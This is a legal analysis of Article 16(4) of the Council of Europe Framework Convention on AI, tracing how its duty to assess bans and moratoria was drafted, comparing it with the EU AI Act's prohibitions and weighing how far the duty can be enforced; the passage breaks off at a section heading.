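# Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe AI Convention: does the duty to assess bans and moratoria have force?

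## What Article 16(4) says and how it was drafted

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Convention) is a treaty on how states should govern AI so as to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. According to the Explanatory Report, the commentary that accompanies the treaty, 68 civil society and industry representatives took part as observers (Council of Europe, 2024). The treaty binds only its Parties, which can be states or the EU, and affects companies only through the measures those Parties take domestically. As a framework convention, it sets out general principles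 and duties, leaves each Party to carry them out in its own legal system, and allows for later instruments on specific issues.

Article 16(4), the AI Convention's provision on bans, requires each Party to assess whether it needs them. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Convention has no list of prohibited practices.

The treaty is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. So far only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU counts toward the five but not the three because it is not a member. Albania became the 21st signatory a month later (Council of Europe, 2026), and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page still showed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. Fifteen of the signatories are members,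 including the United Kingdom, Norway and Ukraine. Switzerland is another, but it is unlikely to ratify early. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the Swiss federal communications office (OFCOM), gives spring 2027 as the date for consulting on the implementing law.

### The wording

The first three paragraphs of Article 16 cover ordinary risk management. Paragraph 1 requires each Party to have measures for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Paragraph 2 lists what those measures should involve, such as considering how severe and probable the harm is, monitoring, documenting and, where appropriate, testing before first use. Paragraph 3 requires Parties to seek to address adverse impacts adequately. These provisions suit systems that stay in use with safeguards, while paragraph 4 covers uses that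 perhaps should not go ahead at all.

The operative words were in place by March 2024, in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy* (2024), which the Committee of Ministers sent to the Parliamentary Assembly for an opinion. Under the draft, each Party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban", or for "other appropriate measures", in the case of "certain uses of artificial intelligence systems" where "it considers such uses" to be incompatible with respect for human rights, the functioning of democracy or the rule of law.

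The treaty uses "shall" for obligations, so a Party must carry out the assessment once the clause applies. But the drafters did not use the treaty's usual formula, that each Party "shall adopt or maintain" measures. On its face, the duty is only procedural, because a Party must assess but does not have to reach a particular result. The paragraph also sets no method or deadline for the assessment and does not require a Party to publish anything.

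Article 16(4) requires each Party to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures." A moratorium is a temporary halt, while a ban has no set end. "Other appropriate measures" could include a licensing scheme, a limit on who may use a system, or stricter safeguards, so a Party can find a use incompatible with human rights without prohibiting it. The measure doesn't have to be a statute, since the Council of Europe's general commentary on the treaty accepts that appropriate administrative measures can be enough.

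Theَ phrase "certain uses" limits the clause to uses of AI rather than technologies. An assessment could cover police scanning a crowd with facial recognition, but not facial recognition as such. The treaty's general limits on scope also apply. Article 3 excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and a Party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities comply with international law.

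Each Party chooses whether to apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty, which include Article 16, to private companies or to take "other appropriate measures" instead. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database, Norway will apply the chapters, the EU will apply them through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Ukraine, once bound, would therefore seem to have to carry out the Article 16(4) assessment for uses of AI by its public authorities and those acting on their behalf, but not necessarily for other private uses. This is an inference from the treaty's structure, and the declarations do not cover the point.

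In the phrase "where it considers", "it" is the Party. This wording makes Article 16(4) look like a self-judging clause, a treaty term that applies when the state itself considers a condition to be met. On a literal reading, a Party must assess whether to ban a use only after concluding that the use is incompatible, so a government that never reached that conclusion would never have to assess anything. Whether the literal reading is right is the main point of dispute about the clause.

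Article 16 does not define "incompatible" or give examples. The word seems to set a stricter test than "risky", the idea behind the first three paragraphs, because it concerns whether a use can be reconciled with human rights at all. Human rights, democracy and the rule of law are listed as alternatives, so a use that undermines elections could qualify without violating anyone's individual rights.

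### From the Zero Draft to the final text

The negotiations started from something much stronger. In June 2022 the chair of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, the body that negotiated the treaty, put forward the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022). Article 14 of that draft was a list of practices that "shall be banned":

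- public authorities' use of AI with biometrics to identify or categorise people or to infer their emotions
- social scoring that determines access to essential services and leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
- any other use by public authorities for purposes incompatible with the core values of democratic societies, where the use has no legitimate aim and is not necessary

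Article 13 required Parties to make a full or partial moratorium or ban legally possible for systems that were not on the list but posed "unacceptable levels of risk". A state should consider a ban only where the risk had been identified "on an objective basis" and where, after careful examination, no other measure could mitigate it. Each Party also had to set up independent review procedures so that it could lift a ban once the risk had fallen. Article 18(2), on national supervisory authorities, required "efficient procedures" for imposing a moratorium or ban on the design and development of a system as well as on its application.

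Some early reactions are public because Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained and published the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Japan listed every paragraph of Articles 13, 14 and 18 among provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and doubtful in practice. Sweden asked why the draft singled out biometrics and social scoring, and how the committee would settle the final list. Malta argued that if social scoring is wrong, the law should regulate social scoring itself, not merely the use of AI for it. Türkiye, by contrast, wanted the committee to bring in its predecessor's more detailed work, especially on risk levels and on bans and moratoria.

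After that, less of the drafting is documented. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, citing the news site Euractiv, reports that the drafting moved into a closed group at the request of the United States, which did not want countries' positions to become public. Drafts were still published before the March 2024 version. They were the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) in January, the Council of Europe's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), and the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December after a second reading.

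| Text | What each Party must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft, June 2022 (Arts 13, 14, 18(2)) | Ban the listed practices; make other bans possible; have procedures for imposing them | For unlisted systems: unacceptable risk, objectively identified, that nothing else can mitigate |
| Revised Zero Draft, January 2023 (Art. 24(3)) | "Provide for the possibility of imposing a moratorium or ban" | The competent domestic authority considers it "appropriate and necessary" |
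| July 2023 draft (Art. 15(3)) | "Put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" | The practices "are considered incompatible" with the three values |
| December 2023 draft (Art. 16(3)) | Same as July, with the whole article in square brackets | Same as July |
| March 2024 text (Art. 16(4)) | "Assess the need for" a moratorium, ban or other appropriate measures | The Party "considers" the uses incompatible |

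The provision weakened unevenly. The January 2023 revision removed the listed bans, and no later draft restored them. It also dropped the objective test and left the decision to a domestic authority, so the text allowed national discretion more than a year before it included the words "it considers". The July draft was somewhat stronger. It would have required every Party to have a working legal route to a ban or some other measure, even if the Party never used it. But that wording had little support. An asterisk marks the July article as a proposal from the chair that the committee had not yet discussed, and in December the article was still in square brackets, which usually mean that negotiators have not agreed on a text.

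Between December and March, the duty to "put in place mechanisms" then became a duty to "assess the need for" the measures. In the same sentence, "are considered incompatible", which left open who decides, became "it considers", which leaves the decision to each Party. A smaller edit instead broadened the provision by changing "and the rule of law" to "or the rule of law", which removed any suggestion that a use must be incompatible with all three values at once.

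The positions that states took in this last phase are confidential, so there is no way to document who asked for the softer verb or why. A plausible guess is that states with Japan's doubts pushed for it.

### The Explanatory Report and its weight

The drafters explain the clause in two paragraphs of the Explanatory Report. Under paragraph 111, each Party decides which uses are "incompatible" and whether the situation calls for a moratorium, a ban or some other measure. The paragraph ends with a warning that such uses could pose excessive risks without measures "prohibiting, limiting or otherwise regulating" them.

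Paragraph 112 guides Parties on how to use that freedom. Because moratoria and bans are serious steps, a Party should consider them only where it finds that a particular use poses an "unacceptable risk". It may first consider whether anything could mitigate the risk. Any measure should have a review procedure so that the Party can update or reverse it. The drafters also note that public consultation is important.

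Much of this comes from the old Article 13, which was softened and moved from the treaty into the commentary. The threshold is still unacceptable risk, but it now rests on the Party's own assessment instead of an objective basis. Article 13 made looking for mitigation a condition of any ban, whereas the commentary gives it as an example of what "further consideration may include". Review is still included but no longer has to be independent. The new version is broader in one respect. The Zero Draft provided for review only so that a state could lift a ban, while paragraph 112 also mentions new unacceptable practices as a reason to update measures, which suggests that review can also lead to more restrictions.

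The surviving text of Article 13 is mostly the part that restrained states from imposing bans. The requirement that states be able to impose them was dropped from both the treaty and these two paragraphs.

The commentary's weight depends on the rules of interpretation in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states generally accept as customary law. Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes agreements that all the parties made in connection with concluding the treaty, and instruments that some parties made in that connection and the others accepted as related to the treaty. Under Article 32, an interpreter may use supplementary means, such as the preparatory work, to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, or to determine the meaning where Article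 31 leaves it ambiguous, obscure, or manifestly absurd or unreasonable.

The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the treaty must be understood in the setting of its adoption, as an instrument negotiated within the Council of Europe. The Explanatory Report is part of that setting, and in principle it could be used to interpret the treaty under either Article 31 or Article 32 of the Vienna Convention. Article 32 looks like the safer basis, although this is an argument from the Vienna Convention's wording and not a settled view. The Council of Europe states at the outset of the report that it is not "an instrument providing an authoritative interpretation", only something that may help in understanding the text. The report also went to the Committee of Ministers, where neither the EU nor the United States has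 a seat, so it would be difficult to show that all the future Parties had accepted it, which makes Article 31 harder to rely on.

If that is right, the two paragraphs carry different weight in interpreting Article 16(4). Paragraph 111 confirms that the Party decides, which "it considers" already conveys, and Article 32 plainly allows the paragraph to be used that way. But nothing in Article 16(4) corresponds to the threshold of "unacceptable risk". A Party that banned a use it considered incompatible with human rights, without first finding an unacceptable risk, would depart from the drafters' advice but would not breach the treaty. Article 22 in any case leaves Parties free to give wider protection than the treaty requires.

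The earlier drafts are also preparatory work, and they make it hard to argue that "assess the need for" implies a duty to have a legal mechanism for bans. The negotiators had explicit wording for such a duty in front of them in December 2023 and removed it.

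## The view that the clause leaves bans wholly to each state

Critics argue that the negotiated wording leaves each state free to decide on bans. The most direct criticism of Article 16(4) came from within the Council of Europe. In April 2024 its Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, had to give an opinion on the finished draft. The rapporteur, Icelandic member Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, objected in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the paragraph "leaves too much leeway to the Parties". She wrote that it obliges them only to assess the need for a measure, and that each Party decides for itself what is incompatible.

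Her replacement text would have required each Party to "put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban or limitations". Most of that wording came from the July 2023 draft, but "limitations" replaced the looser "other appropriate measures". She also restored the phrase "are considered incompatible", and explained that either domestic authorities or the Conference of the Parties, the body of state representatives that will follow up on the treaty, could make that finding. A government would then no longer have been the only judge of whether a use was incompatible. The Assembly's legal affairs committee included the amendment in its draft opinion. According to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*, the Assembly approved the draft treaty unanimously on 18 April. The Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty a month later with "assess the need for" still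 in it.

Most other critics complained more broadly that the treaty bans nothing. Ævarsdóttir's report collects several of their statements. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regretted the absence of "red lines" and noted that neither the draft nor its Explanatory Report gave clear criteria or any example of a prohibited use. Amnesty International wanted the treaty to ban public facial recognition and predictive policing, among other practices. The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions and the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights asked for clear criteria for bans. Their request is closer to a criticism of Article 16(4), because common criteria would limit what a Party could decide under "it considers". However, neither statement, as Ævarsdóttir quotes it, mentions that paragraph.

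Later commentary is also mostly about the treaty in general. In EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law criticised "imprecise language" on states' obligations and doubted that anyone could enforce them. Hoxtell's report for the Global Public Policy Institute, *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), warned that the treaty's flexibility could create a blind spot for harmful applications and lead to uneven implementation. Its only line on bans, that authorities "should also be allowed to impose bans or moratoria", goes further than the treaty, because the negotiators dropped that requirement. Stoyanova disagrees with the general criticism, arguing that the treaty leaves out risk categories because it is more abstract than the AI Act, and that abstract obligations are not necessarily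 weaker.

### The argument in three steps

The case that Article 16(4) is empty can be put like this:

1. The duty arises only once a Party itself considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
2. The Party then has to assess whether a measure is needed, and nothing more.
3. The measure can be milder than a moratorium or a ban, because "other appropriate measures" also count.

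A state that never makes the finding of incompatibility therefore owes nothing under the paragraph. Ævarsdóttir made the points about who decides and about the duty being only to assess. The point about milder measures and the conclusion are arguments from the wording, although her switch to "limitations" suggests she also thought the list of options was too loose.

Suppose a Party's immigration service uses AI to infer emotions from the faces of asylum seekers during interviews. If the responsible ministry thinks this is compatible with human rights, it has nothing to assess under Article 16(4), even if many outside experts disagree. If the ministry finds the practice incompatible, it must consider whether a ban is needed, but it could conclude that better training for interviewers is enough.

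The clause is weak mainly because each state decides for itself whether a use is incompatible with human rights. A government will rarely say this about one of its own programmes, partly because anyone suing over the programme could quote the statement in court. So the clause will probably apply most often to uses that a government already wants to stop, where it is least needed. The Explanatory Report supports this reading by leaving the finding to each Party. The Council of Europe's own announcement of the treaty, reproduced in CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), described a wider duty. It referred to uses whose risks "may be incompatible with human rights standards" without mentioning who decides, but as a press release it can't change the treaty's wording.

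The point about milder measures adds less than it seems to, because a Party that only has to assess need not adopt any measure. The phrase "other appropriate measures" would matter only if "assess" implied some obligation to act on the result, which a Party could then meet by issuing guidance instead of a ban.

The argument also covers only paragraph 4, so a state that owes nothing under that paragraph must still identify, assess and mitigate risks under the rest of Article 16. The argument depends on reading "it considers" as giving the state unlimited discretion, which is doubtful if the state must exercise that discretion in good faith.

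### What the treaty's scope removes

The treaty's exclusions for national security and national defence also remove some of the most sensitive uses of AI from Article 16(4), but ordinary policing remains covered. The draft Explanatory Report, as Ævarsdóttir quotes it, kept regular law enforcement within the treaty as long as national security interests are not at stake. A police force scanning a station for wanted burglars would therefore be covered, while an intelligence service scanning the same station for foreign agents might not be. The government running the system will presumably be the first to decide whether national security is at stake.

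The network of human rights institutions warned that the exempt uses could include heightened surveillance and data collection that affect free assembly and expression. Many calls for bans concern this kind of surveillance. Ævarsdóttir thought the exemption unjustified, because the ECHR already lets states restrict rights for national security if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. She also noted that Parties must report to the Conference of the Parties on how they deal with private companies, but not on how they use the security exemption.

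Hoxtell's interviews with participants suggest that US officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments that disrespect human rights could not easily join. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had no mandate to agree, because member states had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act. The security exemption therefore did not come from the United States, which critics often blame for weakening the treaty.

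The US did get what it wanted on private companies, because Article 3(1)(b) lets each Party either apply Chapters II to VI to them or take other measures. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, though the second seems to leave states wider discretion. She cites the Explanatory Report, which allows "administrative and voluntary measures" and does not always require new legislation. In its announcement, the Council of Europe defended the choice as necessary because legal systems differ around the world.

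The three declarations so far show what this means for Article 16(4):

- **Norway**, which chose the chapters, would have to assess the need for a ban if it considered employers' use of emotion recognition on staff incompatible with human rights.
- **Ukraine**, which chose other measures, could respond to the same software with a voluntary code for employers and never carry out an Article 16(4) assessment.
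- **The EU** limited its declaration to the Council of Europe to private actors that market, make available or use AI systems "in the European Union", so a system that a European company builds only for export would seem to fall outside it.

The consequences for each are inferred from the declarations, none of which mentions bans. Parties can change their declarations at any time, and the drafters expected those that chose other measures to develop their approach. Ævarsdóttir called the system "à la carte" and wanted every Council of Europe member to choose full application.

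### The contrast with the AI Act

Under the AI Act, the EU's legislature decided for itself which practices were unacceptable and banned them. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 prohibits eight kinds of practice:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
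- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation
- identifying people remotely in real time in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions

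The EU AI Act's bans have applied to companies and public authorities since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Convention has nothing comparable. Woll (2025), in *Das Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über KI und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*, contrasts the AI Act's binding rules and sanctions with the Convention's reliance on cooperation and political accountability.

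But the AI Act's list has gaps too. Police may use real-time biometric identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, but in urgent cases police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Each member state decides whether to allow these uses. The AI Act does not cover military or national security uses of AI.

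Even the EU, which has far more power over its members than the Council of Europe has, left part of its most disputed ban to national governments. But the AI Act limits what those governments may allow. A member state can't add shoplifting to the permitted purposes, for example. Article 16(4) sets no such limit on a Party to the AI Convention that considers scanning crowds for shoplifters acceptable.

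It is unclear what the clause adds for the EU. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) provided for the EU to implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, and cited the Act's prohibitions as one way the Act and the treaty fit together. The Act also has its own duty to review bans. Article 112, as adopted, requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans in Article 5 needs amending, and to report its findings to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU. This duty is stronger than Article 16(4) because it sets a timetable, requires a report to named institutions, and does not depend on anyone first finding a use incompatible.

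For now, the clause adds almost nothing to what the EU already has to do, but it could matter more later. The yearly review lasts only as long as the Commission's delegated powers under the AI Act, initially until August 2029, and the EU's legislature could end the review sooner. The treaty duty would continue as long as the EU remained a Party, although it would not stop the EU from repealing a ban.

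De Conca argues in *Retroactive Implementation* that the AI Act is the wrong instrument for implementing the treaty, because it is a product safety law, suited to hazards that technical and procedural measures can fix, and protecting human rights requires more than that. The objection is weaker for the bans in Article 5 than for most of the Act, since a ban does not assume that a technical fix exists. But it suggests a role for Article 16(4), which could prompt the EU to consider AI uses that are technically safe but incompatible with democracy or human rights.

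### Could a worldwide treaty have had a list of bans?

Defenders of the treaty reply that a text open to states worldwide could not have been this specific. Hoxtell reports that the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, cared more about wide participation than about an ambitious text. The United States, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also pressed for flexibility. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiations, argued that effective rules had to be "binding yet flexible". Ævarsdóttir herself accepted that the treaty needed room for different legal traditions. These positions all concern the treaty as a whole, not a list of bans specifically.

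Some evidence supports the reply. Japan objected in 2022 to the list of bans in the Zero Draft, and in the same Council of Europe compilation of comments, Switzerland asked for states to have "as much leeway as possible" in designing national mechanisms. Stoyanova recounts that the study preceding the negotiations favoured a framework convention partly because states would be more willing to join one. That fits a broader pattern, described in the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, in which fewer states ratify human rights treaties when the provisions are more rigid. Five states outside the Council of Europe have signed the Convention: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

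Other evidence weakens the reply. The firmest US objection that Hoxtell documents was to binding rules for private companies, but the Zero Draft's bans were mostly aimed at public authorities, which the United States was willing to regulate. The list of bans was also gone by January 2023, and Hoxtell dates the start of serious negotiations to that spring. The chair and secretariat may therefore have removed it because they expected resistance, rather than because states had fought over it and lost. The flexibility has brought no ratifications from outside Europe so far, and Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify under the Trump administration.

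Even if the reply is right about a list, it does not fully answer Ævarsdóttir, whose amendment had no list. It would have required each Party to have a legal way of imposing a ban or a limitation, and left open which uses to restrict. Some states might have refused that too, since Japan also objected in 2022 to the Zero Draft's requirement that bans be legally possible. But Japan was commenting on an early draft and did not threaten to stay out of the treaty, so its objections are weak evidence that requiring such a mechanism would have deprived the treaty of its wider membership.

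## The view that the duty to assess has procedural force

Even if each state decides for itself about bans, Article 16(4) has some force if the assessment is compulsory. Stoyanova reads the assessment as compulsory in her December 2025 article in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*. She finds no obligation to ban any system, but says the Parties take on a "procedural obligation" to assess whether they need a moratorium or a ban. She cites the paragraph as Article 16(3), its number in the December 2023 draft, although she quotes the adopted wording.

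Few other scholars have written about Article 16(4), and Stoyanova gives it only a few lines and does not discuss what would breach the duty or who could enforce it. The reading rests mainly on the words "shall assess", which Ævarsdóttir also took to create an obligation.

Stoyanova also criticises the drafting of Article 16. Its first three paragraphs refer variously to "risks", "adverse impacts" and "actual and potential impacts", while the fourth uses "incompatible" without explaining how that relates to the other terms. This matters for a procedural duty because it is unclear when ordinary risk management should lead to an assessment under paragraph 4. Suppose a welfare agency finds through monitoring that its fraud-detection software wrongly flags immigrants three times as often as other claimants. That is plainly an adverse impact, but whether it also makes the use incompatible with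 human rights may depend on whether the agency can correct or justify the difference, and Article 16 has no rule for deciding this.

Her wider argument, that a treaty without risk categories need not be weaker, gives this reading some support. Under the AI Act, a system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a "narrow procedural task". Software that sorts asylum files might avoid the stricter rules this way, even though the final decision could be disastrous for the applicant. The AI Convention has no such category, so a Party could still find that use incompatible and have to assess it. But Stoyanova's comparison is about high-risk systems. The AI Act's bans have specific exceptions but no general exemption of this kind, so they restrict a government far more than a duty to assess does.

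### What would count as a breach

The clearest breach would be for a Party to find a use of AI incompatible with human rights and then not assess whether a ban or moratorium is needed. Another Party could point this out without proving that the system had harmed anyone or that a ban was the right answer. Many human rights claims are harder to establish. Stoyanova explains that whether a state has failed to prevent harm depends on what it knew about the risk, whether measures could have made a difference, and whether it was reasonable to expect the state to take them. A Party would not have to show any of this to establish that no assessment took place.

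The Party is the whole state, not just its government, so a government may not escape the duty by never making the finding itself. Under general international law, the acts of courts, parliaments and local authorities count as acts of the state. Stoyanova uses this rule to explain which public bodies the treaty covers. The rule might also help identify who can "consider" a use incompatible. If a constitutional court ruled that one city's predictive policing violated human rights, the state would arguably have made the finding through its court, and would then have to assess whether to stop the practice elsewhere.

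This argument goes beyond Stoyanova's claims, and no tribunal has tested it. The rule attributes conduct to a state, and holding an opinion is not obviously conduct. The government could also reply that the court had condemned one programme, not a type of use. But if the argument is right, it removes part of the objection that the clause is empty, because courts rule against their own governments fairly often.

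A sham assessment is harder to identify. Suppose a ministry concludes that the welfare software is incompatible with human rights, renews the supplier's contract for five years, and a week later files a one-page memo finding that no measures are necessary. The memo is formally an assessment, but it came too late to influence the renewal. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires states to perform their treaty obligations in good faith, and the ministry's conduct would be difficult to defend on that standard. Other warning signs would be a lack of evidence about how the software works in practice, or a failure to consider any option except continuing to use it.

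A ministry that seriously considered a ban and chose tighter limits instead would not breach Article 16(4), even if most experts thought it had chosen badly. Article 16(4) sets no deadline for the assessment, but postponing it indefinitely would amount to not doing it.

### What a proper assessment would cover

The Council of Europe's commentary on Article 16 gives some idea of what a serious assessment would involve. Besides its advice on bans, which covers unacceptable risk, mitigation, review and consultation, it has more detailed guidance on assessing risks in general. A ministry that followed this guidance for the welfare software would:

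- estimate how severe and probable the harm is, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it
- take account of the views of claimants, outside technical experts and civil society
- consider the projected benefits for society, including benefits for human rights
- keep records, and where appropriate report adverse impacts publicly
- repeat the assessment as the software or the conditions of its use change

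Elsewhere in the commentary, the drafters ask Parties to consider imbalances of power that could widen existing inequalities, which matter a great deal when an agency can stop someone's income. They suggest methods of public consultation ranging from questionnaires and hearings to citizen juries, and add that governments could tell participants how they used the results. Article 19 makes consultation a soft duty, since a Party must only "seek to ensure" it, "as appropriate", on important questions about AI. A proposed ban would presumably be one of those questions.

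Most of this guidance concerns the risk management measures in the first two paragraphs of Article 16, and paragraph 4 does not refer back to them. A ministry that skipped the hearings would therefore not automatically breach its duty to assess. But ignoring nearly all of the guidance would be evidence that the assessment was not genuine. A Party that had complied with the first two paragraphs would also already have records of the risks, so it could hardly claim that it had too little information to begin an assessment.

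The advice on benefits fits paragraph 4 less well than the rest of the advice. Benefits can help to show that an interference with someone's rights is proportionate, and so compatible with human rights. A Party should therefore have taken benefits into account before concluding that a use is incompatible, and counting them again would make it too easy to decide that no measure is needed.

### Can a court review what a state "considers"?

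International courts and tribunals have reviewed self-judging clauses. Two of their rulings are especially relevant by analogy, although neither concerns AI and Stoyanova does not apply them to Article 16(4).

In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the International Court of Justice (ICJ) considered France's refusal to give Djibouti its investigation file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge found dead in Djibouti in 1995. France relied on a clause in a treaty on mutual assistance in criminal matters that allowed a state to refuse assistance if it "considers" that helping would prejudice its security or other essential interests. The Court accepted that this gave France very wide discretion, but held that France still had to use it in good faith. It found that the investigating judge's reason for refusing, that the file contained intelligence documents, fell within the clause. But France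 had breached a separate requirement to give reasons for any refusal, because it had not given them to Djibouti. The Court observed that giving reasons also lets a state show that it is acting in good faith.

The second ruling, *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), came from a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel. Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on goods crossing Russia to reach Central Asia. Russia relied on a trade rule that lets a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in time of war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that the panel could not review its decision. The panel disagreed and determined for itself that there was an emergency. It left Russia to judge what was necessary, but required good faith and a minimally plausible link between the restrictions and the security interests. The panel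 ruled for Russia because it met both requirements.

The two rulings make it hard to argue that the words "it considers" put Article 16(4) beyond legal review. They also suggest that review would be light, since France and Russia both succeeded on the self-judging part of their case. Review under Article 16(4) could be lighter still, because "it considers" covers the whole question of whether a use is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the WTO case, the phrase did not apply to the part of the rule about the emergency, so the panel could examine that part.

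A more serious difference is that France and Russia used their clauses to escape an obligation, so each had to take a position that judges could examine. Under Article 16(4), the state's opinion triggers the obligation, so a state can avoid it by saying nothing. A government might still breach its duty of good faith if its own records showed that no safeguard could reconcile a use with human rights, but it refused to draw that conclusion. It probably would not breach that duty if it sincerely believed the use was acceptable, however mistaken it was.

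The procedural reading is stronger after a Party has made the finding of incompatibility than before, because "it considers" applies to incompatibility and not to the duty to assess. Whether a ministry carried out an assessment is an ordinary question of fact, and a tribunal would not need to defer to the ministry's opinion about it.

### Who could act on a missing assessment

Any such tribunal would first need jurisdiction. The ICJ could hear Djibouti's case because France agreed to it, and WTO members accept panels in advance. Article 29 of the AI Convention only requires Parties to try to settle disputes peacefully, through negotiation or another method they choose, and lets them involve the Conference of the Parties. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the Parties to a dispute must agree on any procedure for resolving it. One Party could formally ask another why it had not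 done an assessment, but could not use Article 29 to take it to court without its consent. If two states had both accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, one might be able to bring a case against the other there, depending on the terms of their acceptance. The EU, the only ratifier so far, could not, because only states can be parties to ICJ cases.

State reports are a more realistic way to discover a missing assessment. Under Article 24, each Party must report to the Conference within two years of becoming a Party, and periodically after that, on how it applies the treaty to public authorities and deals with private companies. This requirement does not mention Article 16(4), but that clause is part of what Parties must apply to public authorities, so a full report should cover it. The first reports would not be due until spring 2029 even if the four missing ratifications all arrived in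 January 2027, because the treaty would then enter into force on 1 May 2027.

The Conference of the Parties decides the format of those reports, so it could ask every Party which uses it has found incompatible and what it assessed afterwards. Article 23 also allows the Conference to identify problems in applying the treaty and to make recommendations on its interpretation. Ævarsdóttir would have preferred an explicit power to monitor the Parties, but thinks these powers are a sufficient legal basis for reviewing their reports. She also suggests that the Conference could give examples of prohibited uses, which might make it harder for a Party to claim that it had never seen a problem.

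The Conference of the Parties' recommendations would not bind anyone. The Council of Europe's commentary describes them as a possible "joint expression of opinion" that Parties should take into account in good faith. They could still carry legal weight, because Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider later agreements between the parties about a treaty's meaning. A recommendation that all Parties supported, for example that a national court's ruling can count as a finding of incompatibility, might qualify. But the Conference consists of the same governments whose conduct it would discuss, and it must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so a single government could block the rules until the others accepted a weak reporting process.

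National oversight could work faster. Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one independent and impartial body, with adequate powers and resources, to oversee compliance with the treaty. Such a body could ask a ministry for its assessment and publicly criticise the ministry if it had none. Whether the body could order an assessment depends on national law, since Article 26 refers to the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties". If a Party has not written the duty to assess into its own rules, the body might have little to enforce.

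The negotiators also weakened these bodies. Stoyanova traces how the Zero Draft's "national supervisory authorities", whose procedures could have led to bans, became "oversight mechanisms" that no longer had the task of supervising. According to the Council of Europe's commentary, the functions may even be placed within government bodies, provided they are independent enough. Ævarsdóttir proposed adding powers to investigate and to act on complaints, and thought governments should consult the bodies on any ban under Article 16(4). The final Article 26 does not include those powers.

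The main objection to the procedural reading is that nobody outside government can force an assessment. No international court hears individual complaints under the AI Convention, so a claimant whom the welfare software wrongly accused could not challenge the missing assessment in Strasbourg as a breach of this treaty. Article 14 requires Parties to let affected people complain to a competent national authority, which may be the oversight body. But the article deals with remedies for human rights violations, and as Stoyanova points out, the treaty does not link it to the oversight bodies. A person could probably complain about what the software did to them, but might have no standing to complain that the government never considered a ban.

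Defenders of the treaty put their hopes in reporting and peer pressure. Ævarsdóttir expected both to bring "advances over time", but she was writing about private companies, not bans. She also quotes Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, who was disappointed with the draft but argued that the Conference could play a crucial role. He pointed to the committees that had helped turn the organisation's data protection and cybercrime treaties into global benchmarks.

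The comparison with data protection is generous, because that treaty gives individuals specific rights, which makes failures easier to identify. Peer pressure can do little if nobody knows an assessment is missing. If the Conference included the question about incompatible uses in its reporting format, a government would have to describe its assessments or answer "none", and its courts, oversight bodies and campaigners could check that answer against what they knew. Otherwise, a government could ignore Article 16(4) for years without having to explain itself.

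## The view that human rights case law gives the clause its content

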